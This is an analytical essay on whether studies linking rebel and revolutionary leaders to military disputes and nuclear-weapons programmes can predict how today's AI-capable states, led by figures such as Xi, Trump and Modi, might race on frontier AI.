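# Do findings about rebel leaders' risk-taking apply to the states that matter for AI?

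## What did the studies of rebel leaders find?

Between 2010 and 2015, political scientists published several statistical studies of national leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion. They found that in office these leaders start more international disputes than other leaders and pursue nuclear weapons more often. The usual explanation is that people who rebel and survive to govern accept risks that others would refuse.

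The findings may be useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI). A few states can build the most capable AI systems, or control the chips and computing power that others need to build them. Their governments may end up in an AI race, where developers or states speed up their work, possibly making it less safe, for fear that a rival will get there first. If a leader's past predicts an appetite for risk, it might also predict how hard their government would race. But the researchers counted rebels, disputes and bomb programmes, and what their findings imply for AI depends a good deal on how they counted.

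### Why study a leader's past?

Most theories of international relations give little weight to individual leaders. In classic realism, states arm and fight in response to outside threats, and any leader facing the same threat would make much the same choice. Other theories explain states' behavior by alliances, treaties or political institutions, and they also treat the leader as replaceable.

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, started from the opposite assumption, that two leaders in the same position may choose differently because they have lived different lives. In an earlier draft of the article, Horowitz and Stam (2012) proposed that life experiences shape a leader's beliefs and attitude to risk, which then interact with domestic politics to produce policy. Domestic politics matters because even Mao and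 Stalin had to work within a party central committee. Horowitz and Stam also drew on psychological research which found that experiences in late adolescence and early adulthood have large and lasting effects on personality and risk-taking. Taking part in a rebellion, which can be deadly, is often one of those experiences.

Biographers have long believed that leaders' pasts shape their decisions, but a biography of one leader cannot show whether a pattern holds across hundreds. Horowitz and Stam therefore took Archigos, a database of when the world's leaders entered and left office, and added each leader's background. This included whether the leader had rebel experience, meaning that before taking office they had taken part in activity meant to overthrow a government.

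### Rebels, revolutionaries and disputes

The outcome in the early studies is the militarized interstate dispute, a recorded case in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. These disputes range from minor incidents to full wars. Researchers like this measure because wars alone are too rare to provide much data for statistical analysis.

Horowitz and Stam's dataset covers more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The 2012 draft analyzes the data by leader-year (one leader in one year), and its statistical models control for the state's material power, the leader's age, how autocratic the regime is and whether other states have recently challenged it. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in a regular military but never seen combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II. Either background raised the chance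 of starting a dispute in a given year by roughly half. The draft's evidence on rebels was firmer for disputes than for wars. The result for soldiers without combat experience deserves as much attention as the one for rebels, because it means that a leader with no rebel past can belong to a dispute-prone group.

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, used a narrower category. A revolutionary leader, in his sense, came to power by leading an irregular seizure of power and then transformed the country's institutions. (Colgan codes governments, but he treats each leader's continuous time in power as one government, so the two words come to the same thing.)

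Colgan's coding has two tests. First, either the leader must have played a leading role in using armed force against the state on the way to national power, or mass uprisings must have decided the change of government. Hitler passes this test because of his failed coup in the 1920s, although he later reached office by election. Second, the new government must make dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas: the selection and power of the executive, property ownership, the relation of state and religion, the official ideology, the name of the country, the status of ethnic groups and of women, and the presence of a ruling revolutionary council. Iran after 1979 changed at least four of them. Colgan leaves out leaders whom foreign powers installed after a major war. He also leaves out the first government of any new state, because it has no predecessor to compare it with.

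Of 1,076 governments in 170 countries between 1945 and 2001, 84 met these conditions. Colgan counted the disputes in which each state was the aggressor, meaning the side that wanted to change the status quo by force, regardless of who fired first. With population, income, borders and regime type held at average values, a state without a revolutionary government and without much oil was the aggressor in 0.11 disputes a year, or about one every nine years. A revolutionary government raised the rate by 46 percent, to 0.16.

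Oil made a large difference. In states where net oil exports brought in at least a tenth of national income, revolutionary governments started 0.39 disputes a year, while non-revolutionary ones started 0.09. Colgan interprets this to mean that oil money frees a leader from domestic punishment and pays for weapons, which matters mainly when the leader already wants to use them. On that reading, a revolutionary past is only part of the cause, because the leader also needs the means and freedom to act.

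In *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013), Colgan argued that revolutionary leaders start more conflicts because they are ambitious and willing to take risks. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2015), Colgan and Weeks took it as settled that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, and asked what part the resulting regimes play in conflict.

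### Rebels and the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes provide a different test of risk-taking. They take years, are expensive and invite sanctions or even a preventive attack, and a government can usually choose not to start one. In *When Leaders Matter* (a 2013 manuscript, published as a journal article in 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz asked whether former rebels are more willing to pursue nuclear weapons. They examined 1,322 leaders in office from 1945 to 2000 and recorded, for each year, whether the leader was actively trying to build them.

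Only 41 leaders in the sample, from 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons, and pursuit occurs in about 3.1 percent of leader-years. Of the 41, 29 had rebel experience, although former rebels account for only about 36 percent of leader-years. Every one of the 16 countries except the United States and the United Kingdom had a former rebel in power at some point while it was pursuing the bomb. In the 1980s, pursuit occurred in 8.42 percent of leader-years under former rebels and 2.15 percent under other leaders.

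Raw comparisons like this can mislead because the countries that produce rebel leaders may differ in other ways. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a leader pursues the bomb in a given year. They controlled for how the leader took office, recent civil war, regime type, number of neighbours, superpower alliances, civilian nuclear agreements, wealth, trade and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With these factors included, a rebel past adds 2.089 to the logarithm of those odds, which multiplies the odds by about eight.

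To convert odds into probabilities, Fuhrmann and Horowitz held the other factors at their average or most common values. In the paper's best-known figures, they estimated that a former rebel has a nearly 25 percent probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for another leader. The relative risk, the ratio of these probabilities, is 6.42.

The 25 percent is the chance that a former rebel at the very start of his rule is pursuing the bomb, not the chance for a typical former rebel in a typical year. The model includes the number of years a leader has held power without pursuing the bomb, along with the square and the cube of that number. Fuhrmann and Horowitz set all three to zero, and they say in a note that this raises the probabilities for both former rebels and other leaders. On the paper's own coefficients, one year of abstention is enough to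 lower them to roughly 4 percent for a former rebel and half a percent for anyone else. They also point out that rebels who launch a programme tend to do so early, as Qaddafi did in Libya the year after he seized power.

The relative risk is a sounder guide than the absolute figures, though it also moves with the starting point. Fuhrmann and Horowitz give the example of West Germany in 1974, where Helmut Schmidt, who had no rebel past, became chancellor. Their model gives a probability of 0.28 that his government would pursue the bomb, and 0.76 for an otherwise identical West Germany under a former rebel. The odds go up eightfold here too, but the probability does not even triple, because it started high. (West Germany did not in fact build a bomb.)

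### Why would a rebel past matter?

All of these results are correlations. The authors offer several explanations for them, and the explanations do not all concern risk.

The simplest explanation is a selection effect, in which risk-takers become rebels. Rebellion usually fails, and those who lose often go to prison or die. Some foot soldiers are coerced into joining, but people who rise far enough to govern a country afterwards have mostly chosen the danger. They are therefore likely to be risk acceptant, meaning willing to choose a gamble over a safer option of equal expected value, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing over a certain 50. If selection is the full explanation, rebelling did not make these leaders more willing to take risks.

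Confidence drawn from past success is instead an experience effect, in which rebelling changes how a person judges risk. Fuhrmann and Horowitz take the idea from the political scientist Andrew Kennedy, who studied Mao Zedong and Jawaharlal Nehru. Mao had won a civil war against long odds, and he came to office convinced that threats and force would keep working. Choices that alarmed outside observers did not look risky to him, because they resembled earlier choices that had succeeded. A leader like this may have an ordinary dislike of risk but badly overestimate his chances. Past success need not teach a leader to favour force. Horowitz and Stam cite Kennedy's finding that Nehru, whose rebellion was nonviolent, also returned in office to the strategies that had served him earlier in life.

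Fuhrmann and Horowitz put just as much weight on attachment to national independence. Someone who has fought for control of a state knows how easily control can change hands, and may value whatever makes the state hard to invade or coerce. Mao feared that countries without the bomb would have to obey those that had it. Park Chung Hee, who led a coup in South Korea in 1961 and pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s, wrote that Korea should become self-ruling and not rely too heavily on the United States.

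A related explanation is that former rebels distrust allies. For a leader who wants independence, another government's promise of protection is a poor substitute for a weapon of one's own. Charles de Gaulle feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, yet he insisted that France could not leave its defence to NATO. Fuhrmann and Horowitz contrast him with Japan's leaders since the 1950s, none of whom had a rebel past and who generally trusted the American guarantee. In their statistical analysis, alliances with nuclear powers also appear to deter other leaders from pursuing the bomb, but not former rebels. Most of the other proposed mechanisms have less evidence behind them. Still, a cautious leader could also value independence and distrust allies, and might see a bomb as the safe choice.

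Colgan adds two explanations specific to revolutionaries. They have learned to settle political conflict by force and to mobilise a population for it, and they tear down the institutions that might have restrained them. The second explanation concerns the state rather than the leader's character. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, later made a related distinction between the effects of the revolutionary upheaval, which disrupts relations with other states, and the effects of the new leader's administration. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, proposed another explanation, that identity and emotion lead some leaders to take gambles.

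Nobody has separated these explanations. Fuhrmann and Horowitz say their data cannot show whether independence or risk-taking matters more, and that other mechanisms may exist. This uncertainty matters little for predicting disputes or bomb programmes from leaders' pasts, but much more for predicting a new kind of behaviour. A general willingness to take risks might affect almost any kind of decision, whereas the belief that one's country must have its own deterrent is about security.

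### Rebels and revolutionaries are different groups

The studies don't all cover the same leaders. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that only 37 percent of cases overlap between their rebels and Colgan's revolutionary leaders.

Mao, Fidel Castro and Qaddafi appear on both lists, but the two measures differ on other leaders. Rebel experience includes guerrilla fighters, coup plotters, members of wartime resistance movements and leaders of nonviolent independence campaigns. It counts even if the rebellion failed or the leader took office years later by ordinary political means, as several French prime ministers of the 1950s did. Fuhrmann and Horowitz defend this breadth by arguing that their theory is about the act of rebelling and its dangers.

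Colgan's criteria for a revolutionary leader are much stricter. They exclude a general who seizes power in a coup but leaves the country's institutions mostly unchanged. They also exclude Nehru, who counts as a former rebel, because he headed the first government of independent India. Minor participants don't qualify either. Lenin and Stalin count as leaders of the Russian Revolution, but Nikita Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, does not.

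The choice of measure affects the results. When Colgan widened his definition to test whether everyone who takes power irregularly behaves alike, revolutionary governments still differed from the others. Horowitz and Stam found in their draft that rebel experience still predicted disputes after they accounted for Colgan's revolutionaries. There may well be two effects, one of having rebelled and one of having remade a country, and people can easily confuse them when they make claims about "rebel leaders" in general.

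### What an inference to AI would need

None of these researchers studied AI, so applying their results to it raises a question of external validity, which is whether a result found in one set of cases holds for other cases, times or outcomes. Suppose someone cites these studies to argue that a certain government will take more risks with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. For that argument to hold, the state's leader must resemble the leaders in the samples, first of all by having a rebel past. The state must also be similar enough to the others that an average over hundreds of leaders is informative about this one. Finally, speeding up AI work must appeal to the same taste for gambles, or the same wish for independence, as threatening a neighbour or building a bomb.

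If the leader has no rebel past, the argument holds only if the readiness for risk outlived the revolution's senior leaders and passed into the regime they created, through its institutions, its doctrine or the way it picks successors. The studies of individual leaders cannot establish that, because they link the trait to people who rebelled themselves. Establishing it would take evidence about revolutionary regimes under later leaders, and the main places to look are China's party-state and North Korea's ruling family.

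## Do the leaders of the states that matter for AI have rebel backgrounds?

Most of these leaders do not have rebel backgrounds. No AI-capable state has a revolutionary leader in Colgan's narrow sense. Who meets the broad measure, rebel experience, is more debatable. Xi Jinping does not meet it and Donald Trump probably does not, and they lead the two states that matter most. The doubtful cases are leaders who once took part in illegal opposition without clearly trying to overthrow a government.

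### Which states are AI-capable?

An AI-capable state can build frontier AI, or controls computing power or chip production that others need to build it. Only the United States and China can clearly build frontier AI themselves. The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China 30, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea came third with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. These counts are rough because the research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors works. A notable model also need not be a frontier model.

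China's best models have stayed close to America's. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, about a year after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, but the companies are subject to American law.

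China gets much of its AI computing power through smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about 2 million, roughly an eighth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world. The true number smuggled could be less than half the median estimate or more than double it, so China's total is uncertain too.

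Taiwan matters because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although the company's US expansion began operating in 2025. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies specialised materials and equipment. None of these states is likely to win an AI race on its own, but each could slow someone else's programme.

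Other states are trying to become important in AI by investing in computing clusters. The largest project on Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. Epoch AI guesses, very roughly, that it could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s around 2030, more than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world today. Saudi Arabia, India and France have smaller projects, including one-gigawatt sites in India and France. Many of these plans may be delayed or fail. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The United Kingdom and Israel also belong with these states, more for their researchers and chip designers than for their hardware.

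That makes twelve states. The United States is far ahead and China is second. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan come next, because they can block others. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, France, the United Kingdom and Israel come last, since much of their capacity is still only planned. (Canada could join the list on the strength of its one notable model, but it would not change any of the counts below.)

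### Coding leaders who are not in the data

The datasets behind the original findings end too early to include most of today's leaders. Even the most recent, such as the one *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) introduced, stop in 2004. For leaders who took office later, the only option is to apply the researchers' rules by hand.

Former rebels accounted for about 36 percent of leader-years in the period these studies cover. Revolutionary leaders were rarer, governing in 13 percent of country-years between 1955 and 2004. That figure comes from Kim (2016), *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, which used Colgan's data on 85 such leaders and found that they are more likely to begin mass killings. If today's twelve AI-capable states were typical of those decades, about four would be led by a former rebel and one or two by a revolutionary leader.

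The narrow measure counts only leaders who played a leading part in a revolution. The leaders of all twelve states reached office by election, inheritance or party appointment, so the count is zero. Several of these states replace their leaders often, but an ordinary change of government would not alter the count. Most of the twelve are democracies, and Kim found that almost every country-year under a revolutionary leader fell outside the most democratic group of states.

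The broad measure counts even a minor role in a failed rebellion, so applying it means examining each leader's life. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also require that the participant aimed to depose the leader in power, and most of the hard cases depend on this condition.

### Xi and Trump

Xi clearly has no rebel background. He was born in 1953, four years after the Communists took power, and he rose through the party that already governed the country. Having a revolutionary parent doesn't make a leader a former rebel under Fuhrmann and Horowitz's coding. They count Kim Il-sung, who founded North Korea, but not his son and successor, Kim Jong-il. By the same rule, Kim Jong Un doesn't count either.

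Trump is harder to code. He had no record of rebellion when he first took office in 2017. Before he returned in 2025, he had tried to reverse his defeat in the 2020 election, and his supporters had stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress was certifying the result. Politicians and judges have disagreed about whether this was an insurrection and how responsible he was for it.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's rule avoids that dispute because it covers people who tried to depose the leader in power, and in January 2021 that leader was Trump. Political scientists usually call an incumbent's illegal attempt to stay in office a self-coup. Their theory also gives a reason to leave him out, because it concerns people who once had no influence over the organs of the state and learned how easily a regime can fall. A sitting president is in nearly the opposite position. Someone interested only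 in appetite for risk could still treat the episode as evidence about Trump, but the statistical finding would add nothing to that judgement of one man's character.

The "rebel" label has a large effect on the predictions, which makes it tempting to stretch. *Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2015) uses the example of Ukraine in 1994, when the country was giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Its president, Leonid Kuchma, had no rebel past, and the model gives a 9 percent probability that Ukraine would pursue the bomb. With a former rebel as president and everything else the same, the probability rises to 38 percent. A coder who changed one doubtful "no" to "yes" could therefore make a government look about four times as likely to take risks, without any new evidence about it.

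### India, South Korea and Taiwan

Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister in 2014, is the best-known borderline case. In 1975 Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Modi was in his mid-twenties and worked for the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation that her government banned. By his own account he went underground, travelled in disguise and helped distribute banned literature.

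He could reasonably be counted as a former rebel. The work was illegal and could have put him in prison, the opposition wanted Gandhi gone, and the broad measure doesn't require violence or a senior role. But every opposition party wants to remove the leader in power, usually by winning an election. Gandhi's opponents demanded the return of normal politics, and she left office in 1977 after calling an election and losing it. If breaking the rules of an emergency is enough, then almost every dissident under a dictatorship counts as a former rebel, and the category is no longer limited to people who tried to bring down a state.

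Fuhrmann and Horowitz's classification of Indira Gandhi supports the stricter reading. They do not count her as a former rebel, although the British jailed her in 1942 during the campaign for independence. They do count her predecessors Lal Bahadur Shastri and Gulzarilal Nanda, who were also active in the independence movement. A prison term and a link to a movement were apparently not enough to qualify.

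Cases like Modi's make little difference to the original finding. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that their results do not change when they reclassify nonviolent leaders as non-rebels. But that makes the finding weak evidence about Modi. If the correlation holds without the nonviolent cases, it is based largely on guerrillas, coup plotters and wartime fighters, and nobody can tell from it whether someone who handed out banned leaflets, as he did, will take more risks in office.

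Leaders in South Korea and Taiwan are also hard to classify. Both places were under authoritarian rule until 1987, and both had opposition movements whose members risked prison. Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president from 2017 to 2022, was imprisoned as a student for protesting against Park Chung Hee. Whether he counts as a rebel depends on whether he was trying to bring Park down or to make him hold fair elections, and he may not have drawn that distinction as a student. Someone who was 20 in 1987 is 59 in 2026, an ordinary age for a president, so coders would have to ask the same question about each new president from that generation.

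In the other states, there is less likely to be doubt about whether a leader was a rebel. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that Japan had not had a former rebel in office since the 1950s. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom, France and Israel have had no recent struggle that would be an obvious source of former rebels, and the Gulf monarchies pass power within their ruling families.

On the strict reading, Xi, Trump and Modi all count as non-rebels, and a coder might find no former rebels leading any of the twelve states. On the loosest reading, up to four of the twelve leaders could count as former rebels, those of the United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan. That maximum assumes that the presidents of South Korea and Taiwan both have a past in illegal opposition. Four of twelve is close to the postwar average of 36 percent, so a generous coder could conclude that former rebels lead about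 the same share of AI-capable states as they used to lead of all states.

### Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran matter more for military uses of AI than for frontier models, and neither appears in Stanford HAI's list of countries with notable models in 2025. Vladimir Putin does not count as having a rebel background under either measure. He began his career in the KGB, the Soviet security service, and Boris Yeltsin handed him the presidency at the end of 1999.

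Iran is the most likely of these fourteen states to be led by a revolutionary. Its revolution was in 1979, so someone who was 20 then is now 67. Revolutionary leaders also tend to stay in power longer. In Kim's data, about 40 percent lost office within five years, compared with about 70 percent of other leaders. Fuhrmann and Horowitz list Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989, among the former rebels who sought nuclear weapons.

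However, their own table of leaders who pursued nuclear weapons lists two of Iran's presidents, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani and Mohammad Khatami, instead of Khamenei. Rafsanjani was a former rebel, but Khatami was not. If the president counts as Iran's leader, a former rebel stopped leading the nuclear programme in 1997, but if the supreme leader does, a former rebel remained in charge.

Coding Iran today therefore starts with the supreme leader, and an older list of Iranian leaders may be out of date after the 2026 war. A supreme leader who took part in the 1979 revolution counts as a former rebel, which is the broad measure. If he was one of its senior figures, he also counts as a revolutionary leader, which is the narrow measure. Someone too young to have taken part could count only as a former rebel, and only if he had joined some other rebellion.

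### Who led these states when they sought the bomb?

By Fuhrmann and Horowitz's count, nine of the fourteen states also pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Of the 21 leaders of those nine states who pursued the bomb in that period, 15 were former rebels. The last column of the table below gives the age in 2026 of someone who was 20 when each struggle ended.

| State | Leaders who sought the bomb | Former rebels among them | Main struggle behind the coding | Age in 2026 |
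|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1 | 1 (Stalin) | Revolution of 1917 | 129 |
| France | 7 | 7 (including de Gaulle) | Resistance to German occupation, to 1944 | 102 |
| India | 4 | 2 (Shastri, Nanda) | Independence movement, to 1947 | 99 |
| Israel | 2 | 2 (Ben-Gurion, Eshkol) | Struggle for independence, to 1948 | 98 |
| China | 1 | 1 (Mao) | Communist revolution, to 1949 | 97 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 (Park) | Coup of 1961 | 85 |
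| Iran | 2 | 1 (Rafsanjani) | Revolution of 1979 | 67 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | None | – |
| United States | 1 | 0 | None | – |

Taiwan could also be on this list. Fuhrmann and Horowitz leave it out of their main data but mention Taiwan under Chiang Kai-shek, another former rebel, as a plausible case.

Most of the difference between then and now comes from the passage of time. The early nuclear age followed a world war and overlapped with the end of the European empires, so many governments were led by people who had recently fought for control of a state. Iran's is the only struggle in the table whose younger participants are still at a usual age for a national leader. But a founding generation can stay in power for a long time. In Yugoslavia, where Josip Broz Tito led the wartime resistance, six more former rebels pursued the bomb in the 1980s, after his death.

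France exaggerates the contrast because its governments fell so often in the 1950s that seven leaders pursued the bomb in about five years. De Gaulle is also an unusual rebel, since he fought in a regular army uniform. Fuhrmann and Horowitz include him because they apply the same criteria to him as to people who fought colonial rule. They report that leaving out de Gaulle, or every French leader, does not significantly change their results.

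However, the United States was not led by a former rebel when it built the first atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt approved the project largely because he feared that Germany would build one first. This was the only nuclear programme whose leaders clearly saw it as a race, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz's main sample begins in 1945 and so includes only its last months.

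## Can the statistical results be applied to a few powerful states?

One American exception does not refute the finding about former rebels, because a tendency across more than a thousand leaders can hold despite many exceptions. For the same reason, though, we may learn little from it about any single leader. Even in the 1980s, more than nine in ten leader-years under former rebels involved no bomb programme.

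The finding comes from a large, mixed set of countries, but AI-capable states are a small and unusual group, so it may not apply to them. This problem of external validity exists whether or not AI resembles a bomb.

### From an average to a particular group

Suppose a rebel past matters more in some types of state than in others. The effect in a target group of states is then a weighted average:

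$$\text{effect in the target group} = \sum_k w_k \, e_k$$

Here the effect $e_k$, taken from the study, is how much more often the outcome occurs in states of type $k$ under a former rebel than under another leader. The weight $w_k$ is the share of the target group that belongs to that type.

Colgan's results on oil give real numbers to try this with, although his cases are revolutionary governments and his outcome is disputes. In states without much oil, a revolutionary government started 0.05 more disputes a year than other governments did. In major oil exporters it started 0.30 more. Of the twelve AI-capable states, only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are major oil exporters, so the weights are 10/12 and 2/12:

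$$\tfrac{10}{12} \times 0.05 + \tfrac{2}{12} \times 0.30 \approx 0.09$$

Based on the same study, the answer would be 0.05 for the United States and China alone and 0.30, six times as high, for a group of Gulf monarchies.

The calculation assumes that states of the same type respond alike, whether or not they were in the study. It also requires an estimate of the effect for every type of state in the target group, which has to come from comparing cases with and without a rebel or revolutionary leader. If almost no state of a certain type has had such a leader, there are too few cases to make that comparison.

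Nine of the ten AI-capable states without much oil are democracies, and Kim found almost no revolutionary leaders in the most democratic group of states. Treating democracies as a separate type therefore gives them a weight of 9/12, with almost no data for estimating the effect of revolutionary leaders there. With the estimates kept at 0.05 for China and 0.30 for each of the two Gulf states, the weighted average for the twelve is about 0.05 extra disputes a year if revolutionary leaders have no effect in democracies, and about 0.13 if they add 0.1 disputes a year there. There is too little data to tell which is closer.

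The broad measure has fewer gaps, because former rebels such as David Ben-Gurion in Israel and Corazon Aquino in the Philippines did lead democracies. One of Fuhrmann and Horowitz's checks shows how large the remaining gaps are. To compare similar cases, they sorted leader-years into 546 groups by how the leader took office, recent civil war, regime type, number of borders and wealth, then dropped every group that did not contain both a former rebel and another leader. The sample fell from 6,949 leader-years to 4,062, so about two-fifths of the data had no proper comparison.

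An ordinary regression keeps those leader-years. It can produce an estimate for every state, however unusual, because it assumes that a rebel past multiplies the odds by the same number everywhere. Its estimate for a rich, democratic superpower comes largely from data on countries like Libya and Yugoslavia.

Some evidence suggests that a leader's background does not have the same effect everywhere. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had seen combat were generally no more likely than others to start disputes. The exceptions were extremely autocratic regimes and those with weak civilian control of the army, where leaders with combat experience were more likely to use force.

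Weighting the twelve states equally is also a choice. Weighting them by computing power would give the United States about three-quarters of the total. The average would then mostly describe one country, which had no former rebel as president between 1945 and 2000.

### Comparing Trump, Xi and Modi

Even if the nuclear result held in every type of state, it could not rank the leaders of the main AI powers. The reason is visible in the model itself, which has this form:

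$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 2.089\,R + \text{other factors}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a leader pursues nuclear weapons in a given year, and $R$ is 1 for a former rebel and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient of 2.089 gives the eightfold rise in the odds, $p/(1-p)$. That estimate is imprecise, because the standard error of 0.527 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about a threefold to about a 23-fold rise. The version published in 2015 may have a smaller coefficient, since Fuhrmann and Horowitz's summary of it gives a Ukrainian example with a rise from 9 to 38 percent, which implies odds about six times as high.

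Neither Trump nor Xi counts as a former rebel on the usual reading, so $R$ is 0 for both. The difference between them is therefore 2.089 × (0 − 0) = 0, and it would be zero whatever the size of the coefficient.

The model could still give the two governments different odds, but only because of the other factors, most of which describe the state. For example, the model scores regime type from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), and each point towards democracy lowers the log-odds by 0.0844. The odds at the bottom of the scale are therefore about 5.4 times those at the top. On this factor, China would come out as more likely than the United States to seek the bomb, but that would not be evidence about Xi's or Trump's appetite for risk.

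The rebel variable has no value for mild or doubtful cases, so a coder has to decide whether Modi's underground work in the 1970s makes him a former rebel. If it does, his odds are eight times those of an otherwise identical leader, and if not, his past doesn't change them.

A zero doesn't mean that a leader is cautious, either. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who has a zero in the data, started Pakistan's nuclear programme and said his people would eat grass if that was what it took to get a bomb.

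### Which cases produced the nuclear result?

The nuclear data stop in 2000, before most of today's leaders took office. This matters if governments' reasons for seeking the bomb have changed, and there is evidence that they have. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted statistical models to one period at a time, tested how well each model predicted the other periods, and concluded that the drivers of proliferation had shifted over the nuclear age. Fuhrmann and Horowitz partly address this problem by showing that the rebel result holds when they use only the years after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

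The main sample also drops states once they have built the bomb. This makes sense for a study of who seeks nuclear weapons, but it removes the most powerful states early. The United States leaves in 1945, the Soviet Union under Stalin, and China under Mao. Mao is therefore the only leader of Communist China in the main sample, which leaves out Deng Xiaoping, for instance, and offers no evidence of how a Chinese leader without Mao's history would have behaved.

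Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that adding the nuclear states back does not affect the results. That is reassuring about the average finding, but it cannot fill the gap in evidence about those states' leaders, because a leader who inherits an arsenal never has to decide whether to start one.

The test with country fixed effects has a similar limit. This method compares leaders of the same country, so anything permanent about the country, such as its geography, cancels out. It is a good answer to the objection that countries prone to rebellion are also prone to seek the bomb. The rebel coefficient remains large, at 2.325. But the method discards every country that never pursued nuclear weapons, which reduces the sample by 91 percent, from 6,949 observations to 621.

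Five of the twelve AI-capable states drop out in this way: Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and Britain also add nothing to a within-country comparison of leaders' backgrounds, because each country's leaders all had the same kind of background. The result therefore depends on places like Brazil, India and Pakistan, where former rebels and other leaders have both held office.

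Fuhrmann and Horowitz also conclude that a rebel past matters most early in a leader's tenure, because institutions matter more the longer a leader serves. Xi has led China since 2012 and Modi has led India since 2014. If they are right, a former rebel who had served that long would behave much like any other leader.

But the main model does not establish that the risk fades over a leader's rule, although early starters like Qaddafi are real examples. It has no term that lets the rebel effect change with time, so rebel experience multiplies the odds of a programme by eight in every year of a leader's rule. The probability falls with time for all leaders, and much of that fall probably comes from programmes already under way. The model measures time by counting years without a programme, so the count stays low for any leader who has one. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz look only at decisions to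 start a programme, the time terms shrink and are no longer statistically significant.

### Did the pattern hold among powerful states?

Five states had built nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Former rebels, including Stalin, Mao and de Gaulle, led the effort in three of those states, but not in the United States or Britain.

The three rebel cases show that the finding is not only about weak or unstable countries. In Mao's case, there is also direct evidence that the leader's own outlook mattered. He told colleagues in 1958 that other countries would not take China's words seriously while it lacked the bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz cite historical work by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai for the view that Beijing would probably have sought nuclear weapons even without the crises in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait.

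However, three out of five is only weak evidence of a pattern. If each of five states independently had a 36 percent chance of being led by a former rebel, the average rate in the sample, three or more of them would have such a leader about a quarter of the time.

Britain pursued the bomb in the 1940s even though it had an American ally and no rebel in office, which suggests a different explanation for great powers. Perhaps any government with Britain's resources and ambitions would have done the same. If great powers nearly always seek the most important weapon of their time, a leader's past can make little difference. The model is consistent with this, because multiplying the odds by eight raises a 95 percent probability of pursuing the bomb only to 99 percent.

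The United States and China both have strong reasons to develop frontier AI whoever leads them, so a leader's past is unlikely to determine whether they do. It could still affect how they do it, such as how many safety precautions they give up for speed, but the nuclear data can't be used to test this because they cover only whether a leader pursued the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's results hold when they control for each state's overall material capabilities, and when they exclude the poorest countries. The income cut-off is low, at $675 per person, which was China's level in 1955. Neither test shows whether a rebel past has the same effect in strong states as in weak ones. Testing that would require an interaction term, which lets the effect of a rebel past vary with the state's power. Even then, the estimate for great powers would be very imprecise because there are so few of them.

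India's experience is a reason not to read too much into any leader's background. Nehru, Nanda and Shastri, all former rebels, each led the country in 1964. Only Shastri started a nuclear weapons programme, and his rebel past cannot explain the difference, because the other two shared it. The usual explanation is China's first nuclear test that October, a few months after he took office.

### How stable are proliferation statistics?

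The rebel finding comes from a field whose results often conflict. One example is research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Of the 13 quantitative studies tallied in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

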